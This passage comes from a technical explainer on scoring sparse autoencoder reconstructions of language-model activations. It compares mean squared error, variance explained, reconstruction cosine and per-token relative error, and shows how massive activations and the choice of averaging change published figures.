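# Cosine similarity and relative error as scale-free measures of sparse autoencoder reconstruction

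## How sparse autoencoders are scored, and where scale enters

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to decompose a language model's internal vectors. It approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually report the accuracy of the approximation as mean squared error or as the fraction of variance explained. Both scores pool errors across many vectors, and the longest vectors count most. Cosine similarity and relative error instead give every vector the same weight. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the approximation with that of the original, and relative error is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the original.

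### What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. This vector, called an activation and written x, has 768 coordinates in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

Researchers can attach an autoencoder at several points in a network, but the commonest choice is the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, is a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to the vector that came in. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

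Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + Fᵢ(RMSNorm(Hᵢ))

where Hᵢ holds the vectors of all tokens at the entrance to block i, Fᵢ is the block's computation, and RMSNorm rescales each vector to a standard length before the block uses it. The residual stream at any depth is therefore a running sum: the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added since. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

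The autoencoder itself has two parts. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained at OpenAI, they are

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The encoder subtracts a learned bias b from the activation and takes the inner product of the result with each row of W_enc, which has one row for each direction in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest inner products and sets the rest to zero, which gives the coefficients z. The decoder multiplies each nonzero coefficient by the matching column of W_dec, sums the scaled columns and adds b back to get the reconstruction x̂.

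The dictionary holds many more directions than the activation has coordinates, while k stays small. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 3,072 directions with 64 active per token. Other designs limit the number of active directions with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (an L1 penalty), or with a threshold below which a coefficient becomes zero. In all these designs, the limit is why x̂ differs from x. It is also what makes the method useful, since a person can hope to read a list of 64 directions.

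A low reconstruction error does not guarantee a good dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with a single active direction per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. They also observe that this trade-off has dominated the development of new designs, so it matters how people compute accuracy.

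### Mean squared error and variance explained

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates: ‖(3, 4)‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5. Mean squared error is the average, over N tokens, of the squared norm of the miss:

MSE = (1/N) Σ ‖x − x̂‖²

The fraction of variance explained compares the total squared miss with the total squared distance of the activations from their mean x̄:

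FVE = 1 − Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an autoencoder that always returns the mean activation. Many papers report its complement, the fraction of variance unexplained, which Gao and colleagues call normalised mean squared error.

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the activations (3, 4) and (5, 0) as (3, 3) and (4, 0). Each reconstruction is off by a distance of 1, so the mean squared error is 1. The mean activation is (4, 2), and each activation lies at a squared distance of 5 from it, so the variance explained is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Multiplying every activation and reconstruction by 10 increases each error to 10 and the mean squared error to 100. The squared distances from the mean increase to 500 each, so the variance explained is 1 − 200/1,000, still 0.8. The quality of the reconstruction has not changed, so a raw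 mean squared error cannot be interpreted without knowing how large the activations are.

Scale factors have confused people who work with these numbers every day. Joseph Bloom (2024) released twelve autoencoders in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, and a reader of the forum post tried to replicate the figures for two layers but got different ones. Scale factors explained most of the gap in mean squared error. Bloom's code divided the squared error by the variance of the activations in the batch, and the reader's did not. The usual definition also sums over the coordinates of each vector, but both had averaged over them, which shrank Bloom's figures by a factor of 768 and the reader's, for a different model, by 512. The reader called the resulting losses "deceptively low" and suggested that people should perhaps just report variance explained.

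Even that figure had not matched. Bloom's code did not subtract the mean before computing the variance, which made the denominator too large and the score too high. Bloom accepted the correction, recomputed the scores and found them almost unchanged, though the same mistake would inflate the score more where the mean activation is large compared with the spread around it. Another participant noticed a square root in the divisor of Bloom's error term. The term therefore divided a squared error by an unsquared length, so the result still grows tenfold when the activations do.

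Scale also affects training. The squared error grows with the square of the activations' norm, while an L1 penalty on the coefficients grows in proportion to the norm, and norms in GPT-2 rise with depth. Bloom had used the same penalty weight for all layers, which in effect weakened the pressure for sparsity in the later ones; the average number of active directions per token rose from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. The replicating reader proposed training on the unsquared error ‖x − x̂‖, which grows in proportion to the norm as the penalty does, and wondered whether to divide the whole expression by ‖x‖ as well, which would turn the error term into the relative error.

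### The substitution test

Mean squared error and variance explained measure distances between vectors, while the substitution test measures how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model on some text, replaces x with x̂ at the chosen layer, runs the remaining layers on x̂, and compares the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unmodified model.

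There are two common ways to compare them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities Q have moved from the original ones P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) ln(P(w)/Q(w))

with the sum running over every token w in the vocabulary. If the model originally gave two candidates 0.5 each and gives them 0.6 and 0.4 after the replacement, the divergence is about 0.02. Identical predictions give 0. The other comparison uses cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln Q over the tokens that actually came next, and reports how much that loss rises. For Bloom's autoencoders it rose from 3.3 to between 3.32 and 3.57, depending on the layer. The replicating reader at first got much worse losses, for a reason unrelated to scale: Bloom had trained and tested on stretches of 128 tokens, and the reader had tested on longer ones.

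A rise in loss is hard to judge in isolation, so many papers convert it to a percentage. Karvonen and colleagues define the loss recovered as (H* − H₀)/(H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues report that their largest autoencoder, with 16 million directions, scored 98.2% on this measure for GPT-4, even though the same substitution left GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on a tenth of its compute.

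A low reconstruction error does not guarantee a small increase in the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Lieberum and colleagues found that the fraction of variance unexplained was roughly comparable across the places they attached autoencoders, yet replacing the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than replacing the output of a single attention or feed-forward layer. They conjecture that a single layer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it is a small error in what later layers receive.

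### One scale for a dataset, or one for each token

Researchers usually correct for differences of scale by dividing by a constant. Raw activation norms vary over several orders of magnitude between the layers and sites of Gemma 2, so Lieberum and colleagues divided the activations at each site by one number, chosen to make their average squared norm equal to 1. This lets the same training settings work at every layer. Variance explained also uses a single divisor, the total variance of the dataset.

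Dividing all of a layer's activations by the same number does not change the relative differences in norm between tokens. Suppose one token has norm 10 and another has norm 1,000. The rule from *Gemma Scope* divides both by about 707, which gives norms of 0.014 and 1.41, so the second is still a hundred times as long as the first.

Such gaps are common in language models. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, describe residual-stream norms as heavy-tailed, and researchers call the most extreme cases massive activations. Sun and colleagues trace these to one or two early blocks, which write extreme values into a few coordinates of a few tokens. The values stay in the residual stream until a late block cancels them. In Qwen3-8B, the 14th of 72 blocks adds them and the 70th and 72nd remove them, so they are present through most of the network's depth. *A Single Layer to Explain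 Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token reaches hundreds or even thousands of times the magnitude of the others.

Delisle and Tan found that about 0.8% of tokens at layers 7 and 18 of the base version of Qwen3-8B had activation norms more than twenty times the median. No tokens fell between five and twenty times the median, so the long activations form a separate population. These few tokens can determine an autoencoder's score. Delisle and Tan tested a public autoencoder for layer 7 whose makers had left extreme activations out of its training data. Its variance unexplained was 1.02 over all tokens, slightly worse than always predicting the mean, and 0.24 when they excluded the 0.8%.

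*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that token norms differ widely in vision transformers but hardly at all in protein models such as ESM3. In those protein models, using one scale for the whole dataset gives nearly the same result as scaling each token separately.

Scaling each token separately means dividing its activation vector by that vector's norm. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each vector's coordinates and then rescaled the vector to norm 1, before training and before computing any error. Their normalised error has the same formula as the variance unexplained in *Gemma Scope*, but only the *Gemma Scope* figure gives more weight to tokens whose activations have larger norms, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

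Per-token scaling removes each activation's length from the autoencoder's input, so the length must be stored and put back before the reconstruction can return to the model. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one autoencoder on activations from many layers, caches a mean and a spread for each activation for this purpose. Delisle and Tan count the stored length as one extra coefficient beside the 64 sparse ones. In their GPT-2 experiments, per-token scaling made little difference to the loss in the substitution test, which was 4.13 with it and 4.11 without it.

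### Notation, and the question

Three quantities describe the reconstruction of a single token. The reconstruction cosine is c = x·x̂ / (‖x‖‖x̂‖), the cosine of the angle θ between the activation and its reconstruction. The norm ratio is ρ = ‖x̂‖/‖x‖. The relative error is e = ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖. The two tokens from the earlier example have the following values.

| Activation x | Reconstruction x̂ | c | ρ | e |
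|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| perfect reconstruction | x̂ = x | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The measures are scale-free because multiplying x and x̂ by 10, or by a different number for each token, changes none of these values. Variance explained is scale-free only when every token has the same multiplier. Although the two example tokens have the same relative error, the second reconstruction points in exactly the right direction but is too short, while the first is also slightly off in direction.

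It is still unclear whether a measure of reconstruction should ignore the length of a token's activation vector. Naihin and Stambler argue that it largely should, because the normalisation before each block removes most of the length before the block computes anything. But the longest activations may matter to the model. Sun and colleagues find that massive activations work almost like fixed parameters of the model, and an average that weights every token equally gives the few tokens that have them very little total weight. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder without the activations whose norm was more than ten times the median. When they substituted its reconstructions on all tokens, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder whose training included those activations.

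## Cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction

The reconstruction cosine, c = x·x̂ / (‖x‖‖x̂‖), compares the directions of an activation x and its reconstruction x̂ and does not depend on their lengths. The inner product x·x̂ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For the activation (3, 4) and the reconstruction (3, 3), the inner product is 9 + 12 = 21 and the norms are 5 and about 4.24, so c ≈ 21/21.2 ≈ 0.99.

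An autoencoder's score is the average of c over N tokens:

c̄ = (1/N) Σ cᵢ

The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) defines the measure as the mean tokenwise cosine. Every token gets the same weight because each inner product is divided by the norms before averaging. Suppose one token has norm 10 and a cosine of 0.5, another has norm 1,000 and a cosine of 0.99, and each reconstruction has the same norm as its activation. The average cosine is 0.745. Summing the inner products first and then dividing by the total squared norm would give about 0.99, and the token with norm 10 would have no visible effect.

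### Why length has no effect

Multiplying x by a positive number a and x̂ by a positive number b leaves the cosine similarity c unchanged, even if a and b differ. The inner product becomes (ax)·(bx̂) = ab(x·x̂), and the product of the norms becomes ‖ax‖‖bx̂‖ = ab‖x‖‖x̂‖, so the factor ab cancels when the first is divided by the second.

Cosine similarity ignores length. A reconstruction in exactly the right direction has a cosine similarity of 1 even at a hundredth of the right length, or at ten times the right length, where its relative error is 9. Large errors of length do occur. Naihin and Stambler trained a standard autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and found that, for the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. Cosine similarity should therefore be reported with a second number that measures length. Karvonen and colleagues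 provide two in SAEBench, a ratio of norms and the relative reconstruction bias γ, which is the single factor that minimises the squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it.

Multiplying x or x̂ by a positive number does not change the cosine c, but adding the same vector to both does, even though the error x − x̂ stays the same. A large mean activation shared by all tokens can push c close to 1.

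### Reading values near 1

The cosine similarity c between x and x̂ determines the smallest possible relative error. If x̂ has the best length for its direction, the error is the perpendicular distance from x to the line through x̂, which is √(1 − c²) times the length of x. Any other length makes the error larger.

| Cosine c | 1 − c | Angle θ | Smallest possible relative error √(1 − c²) |
|---|---|---|---|
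| 0.8 | 0.2 | 36.9° | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 25.8° | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.2° | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.1° | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 2.6° | 0.045 |

Even at a cosine similarity of 0.95, the error vector is at least 31% as long as the activation. For a small angle θ in radians, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so an angular error of several degrees barely lowers the cosine. Raising the cosine from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the smallest possible error by a factor of about three, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.999, an increase of only 0.009.

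A cosine reported as 0.99 may have been anything from 0.985 to 0.995 before rounding, and the smallest possible squared error is about three times as large at 0.985 as at 0.995.

Both 1 − c and the angle avoid the problem. The smallest possible squared error is 1 − c² = (1 − c)(1 + c). For a good reconstruction, 1 + c is close to 2, so 1 − c is roughly half that error, and halving 1 − c roughly halves the error. The angle is nearly proportional to the unsquared error.

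Another advantage of 1 − c is that its average over tokens is exactly 1 − c̄. The other two columns of the table hold only for single tokens. If the average cosine is 0.95 because every token has a cosine of 0.95, the average relative error is at least 0.31. If it is 0.95 because 95% of tokens are reconstructed perfectly and the other 5% have reconstructions at right angles to the activation, the average relative error can be as low as 0.05. A few percentiles of the cosine would distinguish these two cases. The average angle also has to be computed from the angles of the individual tokens, not from the average cosine.

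### The chance level, and zero vectors

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If the first axis lies along one of them, their cosine is the first coordinate of a unit vector along the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d, and it averages 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. The typical size is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 0.016 for the 4,096 of Llama-3.1-8B.

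Beating chance is a very weak test. A cosine of 0.8 in GPT-2 small is 22 times the typical chance value, yet it leaves an error of at least 60% of the activation's length. Random directions are also a poor model of activations, which often point in similar directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) report an average similarity of about 0.01 between the image model DINOv2's vectors for different images, and a substantially higher one for the other image representations they studied. When activations are similar to each other, even a reconstruction that ignores its input can have a cosine far above 1/√d.

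The cosine is undefined when either vector is zero, because the formula becomes 0/0. A residual-stream activation is practically never zero, but a reconstruction can be, because an autoencoder without a bias returns the zero vector for any token on which no dictionary direction is active. Code commonly adds a small constant to the denominator, which gives such a token a score of 0. This is sensible because a reconstruction of zero has a relative error of 1, the same as the smallest possible error for a reconstruction at a right angle to the activation. However, a reconstruction that shrinks towards zero along the activation's direction keeps a cosine of 1 until it reaches zero, where the score jumps to 0.

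### Other cosines in the same literature

Papers on sparse autoencoders also use cosine similarity to compare the directions in two dictionaries. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction, and a high cosine between two columns means that two features write in similar directions. This comparison needs only the autoencoders' weights, whereas the reconstruction cosine needs activations from text or images. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used both measures in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained autoencoders on medical text and paired each feature of a *Gemma Scope* dictionary with one of their own, with an algorithm that finds the best overall one-to-one matching by cosine.

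A good score on one of these measures implies little about the other. In an experiment from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders trained on a vision model from three random starting points each explained about 98.7% of the variance. When each feature was matched to its closest counterpart in another run, the median cosine was only 0.40, and 29% of features had a counterpart above 0.7. Choosing the closest of many candidates also raises the cosine expected by chance. In 768 dimensions, the best of 6,144 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given direction. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* compares its scores with a random dictionary for this reason. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder columns across runs was still within 1.5%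 of the geometric baseline.

Two features can differ even when their decoder columns closely match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) proves that how similar two features are in direction can vary independently of how similar their activity is across inputs, even when reconstruction is exact. For example, two features with the same direction may never be active on the same token, while two perpendicular features may always be active together. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) adds that a high cosine similarity between features at different layers is not evidence that the earlier one causes the later one.

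Cosine similarity can also be part of the encoder's rule for deciding which features are active, as in the "cosine-scored" autoencoders of Naihin and Stambler. These autoencoders still train on squared error, and their reported reconstruction score is variance explained, so "cosine-scored" does not refer to the cosine between an activation and its reconstruction.

### Published values

The reconstruction cosine is usually a secondary score. On the SAEBench website, Karvonen and colleagues list it beside mean squared error and variance explained as a measure of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. In their conference paper, they emphasize the number of active features (L0) and the loss recovered. The *SAE Bench* software documentation also describes the basic evaluation as "L0 / Loss Recovered". The paper's additional metrics include a maximum cosine similarity between latents,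 which compares features within one dictionary and is easy to mistake for the reconstruction cosine.

SAEBench excludes padding and the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, because some autoencoders never see them in training. This choice matters less for an average cosine than for a pooled error. If 127 tokens each have a cosine of 0.9, adding one token with a cosine of 0 lowers the average only to 0.893. If that token had a massive activation, it could account for almost all of the pooled error.

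O'Neill and colleagues plot the reconstruction cosine against the number of active features for their medical autoencoders and for *Gemma Scope*, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They report higher cosines for the medical autoencoders but give no values in the text. They also report a 15–20% improvement in variance explained. The relative reconstruction bias was close to 1 for both groups, so a systematic difference in length is unlikely to account for the gain.

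*Mind the Tail* (2026), which applies autoencoders to image patches, describes the cosine as complementary to normalised squared error. How much the cosine adds depends on whether the reconstructions have the right length, as results from Grandien and colleagues illustrate. They trained six kinds of autoencoder, each with about 6,100 features, on vectors from the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and on image-patch activations from layer 26 of Google's Gemma-4 E2B. At evaluation, they limited every autoencoder to 64 active features. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the average cosine.

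| Autoencoder | CLIP: FVU | CLIP: c̄ | DINOv2: FVU | DINOv2: c̄ | Gemma-4: FVU | Gemma-4: c̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.110 | 0.944 | 0.203 | 0.895 | 0.192 | 0.899 |
| EWG-SAE (grouped features) | 0.136 | 0.929 | 0.304 | 0.834 | 0.185 | 0.905 |
| ArchMSAE (nested dictionaries) | 0.107 | 0.945 | 0.222 | 0.882 | 0.215 | 0.885 |
| ActMSAE (nested sparsity limits) | 0.112 | 0.942 | 0.232 | 0.877 | 0.205 | 0.891 |
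| MP-SAE (picks features one at a time) | 0.061 | 0.969 | 0.142 | 0.926 | 0.145 | 0.924 |
| H-SAE (two-level hierarchy) | 0.115 | 0.941 | 0.265 | 0.856 | 0.217 | 0.945 |

Grandien and colleagues divide each vector's unexplained variance by that vector's own variance before averaging, so their FVU is a per-token average, unlike the pooled figure in most papers. If every reconstruction had the best length for its direction, the FVU should be near 1 − c², and the cosine c near √(1 − FVU). In 17 of the 18 cases, the reported cosine is within 0.003 of that value, so it adds almost no information beyond the FVU. For comparisons, 1 − c is better than c. On CLIP, MP-SAE's cosine is only 0.025 higher than TopK's, but its 1 − c and FVU are both 45% lower.

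The exception is H-SAE on Gemma-4, which has the worst FVU of the six and the best cosine. With a cosine of 0.945, the FVU could be as low as about 0.107, half the reported figure. Errors of length could produce the gap if the reconstructions were typically about 0.6 or 1.3 times as long as the activations. Differences in centring could also explain it, since H-SAE is the only design of the six with no bias at all, although it also lacks one on CLIP and DINOv2, where its two scores agree. The published figures are not enough to determine the cause.

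With a pooled FVU, the two scores can differ for more ordinary reasons. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four designs with about 20 active features per token on a Pythia and a Gemma language model. For the standard design, BatchTopK, variance explained is 0.94 on Pythia and 0.73 on Gemma, while the cosine is 0.95 and 0.89, respectively. Part of the contrast arises because the cosine curve is flat near its maximum, but 1 − c only roughly doubles between the two models, from 0.05 to 0.11, while the unexplained variance more than quadruples, from 0.06 to 0.27.

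The cosine on Pythia is lower than √0.94 = 0.97, as it would be if the autoencoder reconstructed activations with large norms better than typical ones. On Gemma it is higher than √0.73 = 0.85, which could be because the mean activation raises the cosine but is subtracted when computing variance explained. Within each model, the cosine differs little between designs. To two decimals, three of the four designs score 0.95 on Pythia, and three of the four score 0.89 on Gemma.

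## Error relative to each activation's length

Errors of direction increase the relative error, e = ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, and so do errors of length, which the cosine ignores.

Multiplying x and x̂ by the same positive number a leaves e unchanged, since a‖x − x̂‖/(a‖x‖) = e, but multiplying only x̂ generally changes e. For the activation (5, 0), the reconstruction (4, 0) has a relative error of 0.2. Doubling the reconstruction to (8, 0), or halving it to (2, 0), raises e to 0.6, while the cosine stays at 1.

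Helgerth and Christmann (2026), in *Ratio-based Loss Functions*, give an everyday reason for dividing by the true value. An error of 2 kg in a patient's weight hardly affects the dose for an 80 kg adult, but an 8 kg child weighed as 10 kg gets a dose 25% too high. They also prove that a measure that depends only on the difference between prediction and truth cannot be both scale-free and useful. Rescaling can turn a difference of 1 into 1,000, and a scale-free measure of this kind would have to score both the same. Mean squared error depends only on x − x̂, so it needs a divisor to be scale-free.

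### Squared and unsquared forms

Papers report both e and e². The unsquared form is easier to picture, while e² is easier to compare with the fraction of variance unexplained, which is also a ratio of squares. When e is 0.5, e² is 0.25, so mistaking e² for e would make the error look half as large as it is.

The average of e² is at least the square of the average e, and the two are equal only if every token has the same relative error. Squaring a published average of e therefore gives only a lower bound on the average of e². *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports an average e of 0.574, which it calls the "relative error norm", for one autoencoder on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The average e² for that autoencoder is at least about 0.33, but the exact value depends on how much e varies between tokens.

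The name "normalised mean squared error" is even less informative. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses it for e², as does the example code that OpenAI published with its GPT-2 autoencoders. The accompanying paper by Gao and colleagues uses it for a different ratio. *REINS* (2026), a paper on steering refusals with autoencoder features, uses it for the fraction of variance unexplained, written as a percentage. The last column of the table gives a trivial reconstruction that would score 1, or 100 on the percentage scale.

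| Source | Name | Quantity | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Your SAE looks solved* | relative error norm | average of e | zero vector |
| OpenAI's example code | normalized_mse | e² for each token | zero vector |
| Zaher and colleagues | NMSE | trimmed average of e² | zero vector |
| Gao and colleagues | normalised MSE | squared error on unit-norm activations, divided by that of predicting their mean | mean activation |
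| *REINS* | NMSE | 100 × total squared error / total squared distance from the mean | mean activation |

### Averaging ratios or pooling errors

The squared error of a token is ‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖²e². Substituting this into the pooled error gives

Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖² = Σ‖x‖²e² / Σ‖x‖²

The right-hand side is an average of e² weighted by the squared norm of each token's activation. A token whose activation is ten times as long as another's counts a hundred times as much. The per-token average, (1/N) Σe², weights all tokens equally. The fraction of variance unexplained is like the pooled error, but with activation lengths measured from the mean activation instead of from zero.

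Suppose 99 tokens have norm 10 and e² = 0.5, and one token has norm 1,000 and e² = 0.001. The 99 ordinary tokens each have a squared error of 50, or 4,950 in total, and the long token adds 1,000. The squared norms add up to 9,900 + 1,000,000 = 1,009,900. The pooled error is therefore 5,950/1,009,900, or about 0.6%. The per-token average is (99 × 0.5 + 0.001)/100, or 49.5%.

The long token has 99% of the weight in the pooled error. If the autoencoder returned the zero vector for all 99 other tokens, the pooled error would rise only to 1.1%, and if it reconstructed them all perfectly, the pooled error would fall only to 0.1%, a difference of one percentage point.

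The two kinds of average do not always disagree. They are related by

pooled error = average e² + Cov(‖x‖², e²) / average ‖x‖²

where Cov is the covariance across tokens. If the relative error has nothing to do with the norm, the covariance is zero and the two are the same, however much the norms vary. The pooled error is lower when the autoencoder does relatively better on long activations, and higher when it does relatively worse.

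Autoencoders trained on squared error may reconstruct long activations better, since those contribute most to the loss. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) scores high-norm outlier tokens separately in twelve vision models, and in all twelve the autoencoder reconstructed the outliers better than the tokens as a whole. For the base-size DINOv2, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.039 over all tokens and 0.001 over the outliers. The autoencoder used an average of 29 active features per token overall and 7 per outlier.

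The average cosine over all DINOv2 tokens was 0.911, which puts a lower limit on the average e². For a single token, e² is at least 1 − c², which is at least 1 − c when c lies between 0 and 1. If no token has a negative cosine, the average e² is therefore at least 0.089, more than twice the reported 0.039. This gap is expected if the reported score is pooled and tokens with long activations dominate it.

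A compromise is to divide the total unsquared error by the total length, Σ‖x − x̂‖ / Σ‖x‖, which weights each token by its norm instead of its squared norm. Forecasters call this the weighted absolute percentage error, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) lists it among the alternatives to averaging percentages. In the example with 99 ordinary tokens, the long token's weight falls from 99% to 50%, and the score is 0.37, compared with 0.70 for the per-token average of the unsquared e.

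### Inputs scaled to norm 1

The two kinds of average also agree when all activations have the same length. Gao and colleagues made the lengths equal before training by subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates from each coordinate and scaling the result to norm 1. With ‖x‖ = 1, the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² equals e², so their training loss is the per-token average of e² on the rescaled vectors.

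Their published scores include one more division, by the error of always predicting the mean activation. For vectors of norm 1 with mean m, that error is 1 − ‖m‖², and so

normalised MSE = average e² / (1 − ‖m‖²)

If the mean of the unit vectors has norm 0.5, the divisor is 0.75, and an average e² of 0.15 becomes a normalised error of 0.2. The normalised error is never lower than the average e², and it is much higher if the activations mostly point the same way.

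The relative error here is also measured against the activation after subtracting its coordinate mean, which removes the part that is the same in every coordinate. A vector in a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would lose on average only 1/768 of its squared length, but a vector whose coordinates share a large offset would lose much more. OpenAI's example code instead returns the reconstruction to the original scale and divides the error by the squared norm of the original activation.

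Delisle and Tan measured how much the rescaling changes a pooled score. They computed the fraction of variance unexplained over all directions, then again after removing the direction along which activations vary most, which massive activations can dominate. For the same OpenAI dictionary for GPT-2, removing that direction multiplied the fraction by 10.9 on the original activations and by 1.03 on the rescaled ones. The overall score on the original activations therefore understated the error in the remaining directions by a factor of about ten.

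Researchers still use this preprocessing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a normalised error of 0.129 on centred, unit-norm activations and concludes that the autoencoder preserves most of the semantic variance. The average e² is at most 0.129, whether or not the reported figure was divided by the mean's error. The root-mean-square error could therefore be as much as 36% of an activation's length.

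### Very short activations

Dividing by ‖x‖ can let a token with a very small activation dominate the average. Suppose an activation has norm 0.01 and its reconstruction misses by a distance of 1. Then e = 100, and this token alone adds 1 to the average over 100 tokens. If the other 99 each have e = 0.5, the average is 1.495, and two-thirds of it comes from this one token. Squaring the error makes the problem worse, because e² is 10,000 and adds 100 to the average. The same token adds almost nothing to a pooled error.

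Such a large relative error can easily arise in an autoencoder trained on unscaled activations. Its reconstruction includes the learned bias b, so when no dictionary direction is active it returns b, however short the activation was. An error of 1 also adds little to the training loss if ordinary tokens have squared errors of 50. Scaling each activation to norm 1 before encoding largely avoids this, because restoring a short activation's original length also shrinks the error.

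The mean absolute percentage error, which is the average of e for single numbers, has the same problem. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives the example of a target uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Every constant prediction other than 0 has an infinite expected error, because values near zero are too common, while predicting 0 has an expected error of 1. This is less of a problem for activations because they have hundreds of coordinates. If they are spread smoothly around the origin in 768 dimensions, the share within a distance r of it shrinks as r^768, which is fast enough to keep the expected error finite. But even a finite expected error can be a poor guide when a few tokens dominate the sample average.

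Several methods limit the effect of those tokens. The table applies them to the example of 99 tokens with norm 10 and e = 0.5, and one token with norm 0.01 and e = 100.

| Summary of e | Result | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.495 | how well the other 99 tokens did |
| Median | 0.5 | failures on just under half of all tokens |
| Average without the top and bottom 5% | 0.5 | failures on up to 5% of tokens |
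| Adding 1 to every denominator | 0.46 | errors on activations much shorter than 1 |
| Excluding norms below 1 | 0.5 | everything about the excluded tokens |

Zaher and colleagues studied how reconstruction error changes with layer and dictionary size across the 844 *Gemma Scope* autoencoders for the residual stream of two Gemma 2 models. They computed e² for each token, discarded the lowest and highest 5% of the values, and averaged the rest. The untrimmed average was unstable. In the six cases they plotted, the upper tail dominated it and pulled it away from the median, while the trimmed average stayed close to the median. Using the median or the geometric mean instead changed the R² of their later regressions by at most 0.03, and cosine distance gave similar results.

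They attribute the outliers to a few tokens with unusually small or large norms, and say that the normalisation alone produces them. That can explain the outliers with small norms, but a large norm makes e² smaller, so a long activation can reach the upper tail only if its absolute error is also large, which would be a real failure of the autoencoder. Trimming removes both kinds of token. This does little harm to a study of typical tokens, but it would be a bad choice for checking whether an autoencoder handles massive activations, which can make up less than 1% of tokens.

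Trimming by error may also score two autoencoders on different tokens, since each has its own worst 5%. Excluding tokens by norm avoids this, because the norm does not depend on the autoencoder, but the cutoff is hard to choose. The choice may hardly matter for long activations, because of the gap between ordinary and massive norms described in the first section. Delisle and Tan's ratio, which was 10.9 for GPT-2, was between 92 and 220 for public Qwen dictionaries and fell to about 1.03 when they excluded the massive activations. Short activations may have no such gap in their norms, in which case the score would depend on the cutoff.

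Adding a constant to the denominator is common in code. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) suggests it for targets near zero, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains autoencoders on models that control robots, adds one when scaling activations to unit norm. A tiny constant such as 10⁻⁸ only prevents division by zero and would leave the e of 100 unchanged. A constant large enough to help makes the measure depend on scale again. If every activation and reconstruction in the example were ten times as long, the result would no longer be 0.46. Setting the constant to a fixed share of the median norm would make the measure scale-free again.

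The plain average is still worth reporting next to a robust one. If the average of e is 1.495 and the median is 0.5, a reader knows that a few tokens have very large relative errors and can check their norms.

### Reconstructions that are too short or too long

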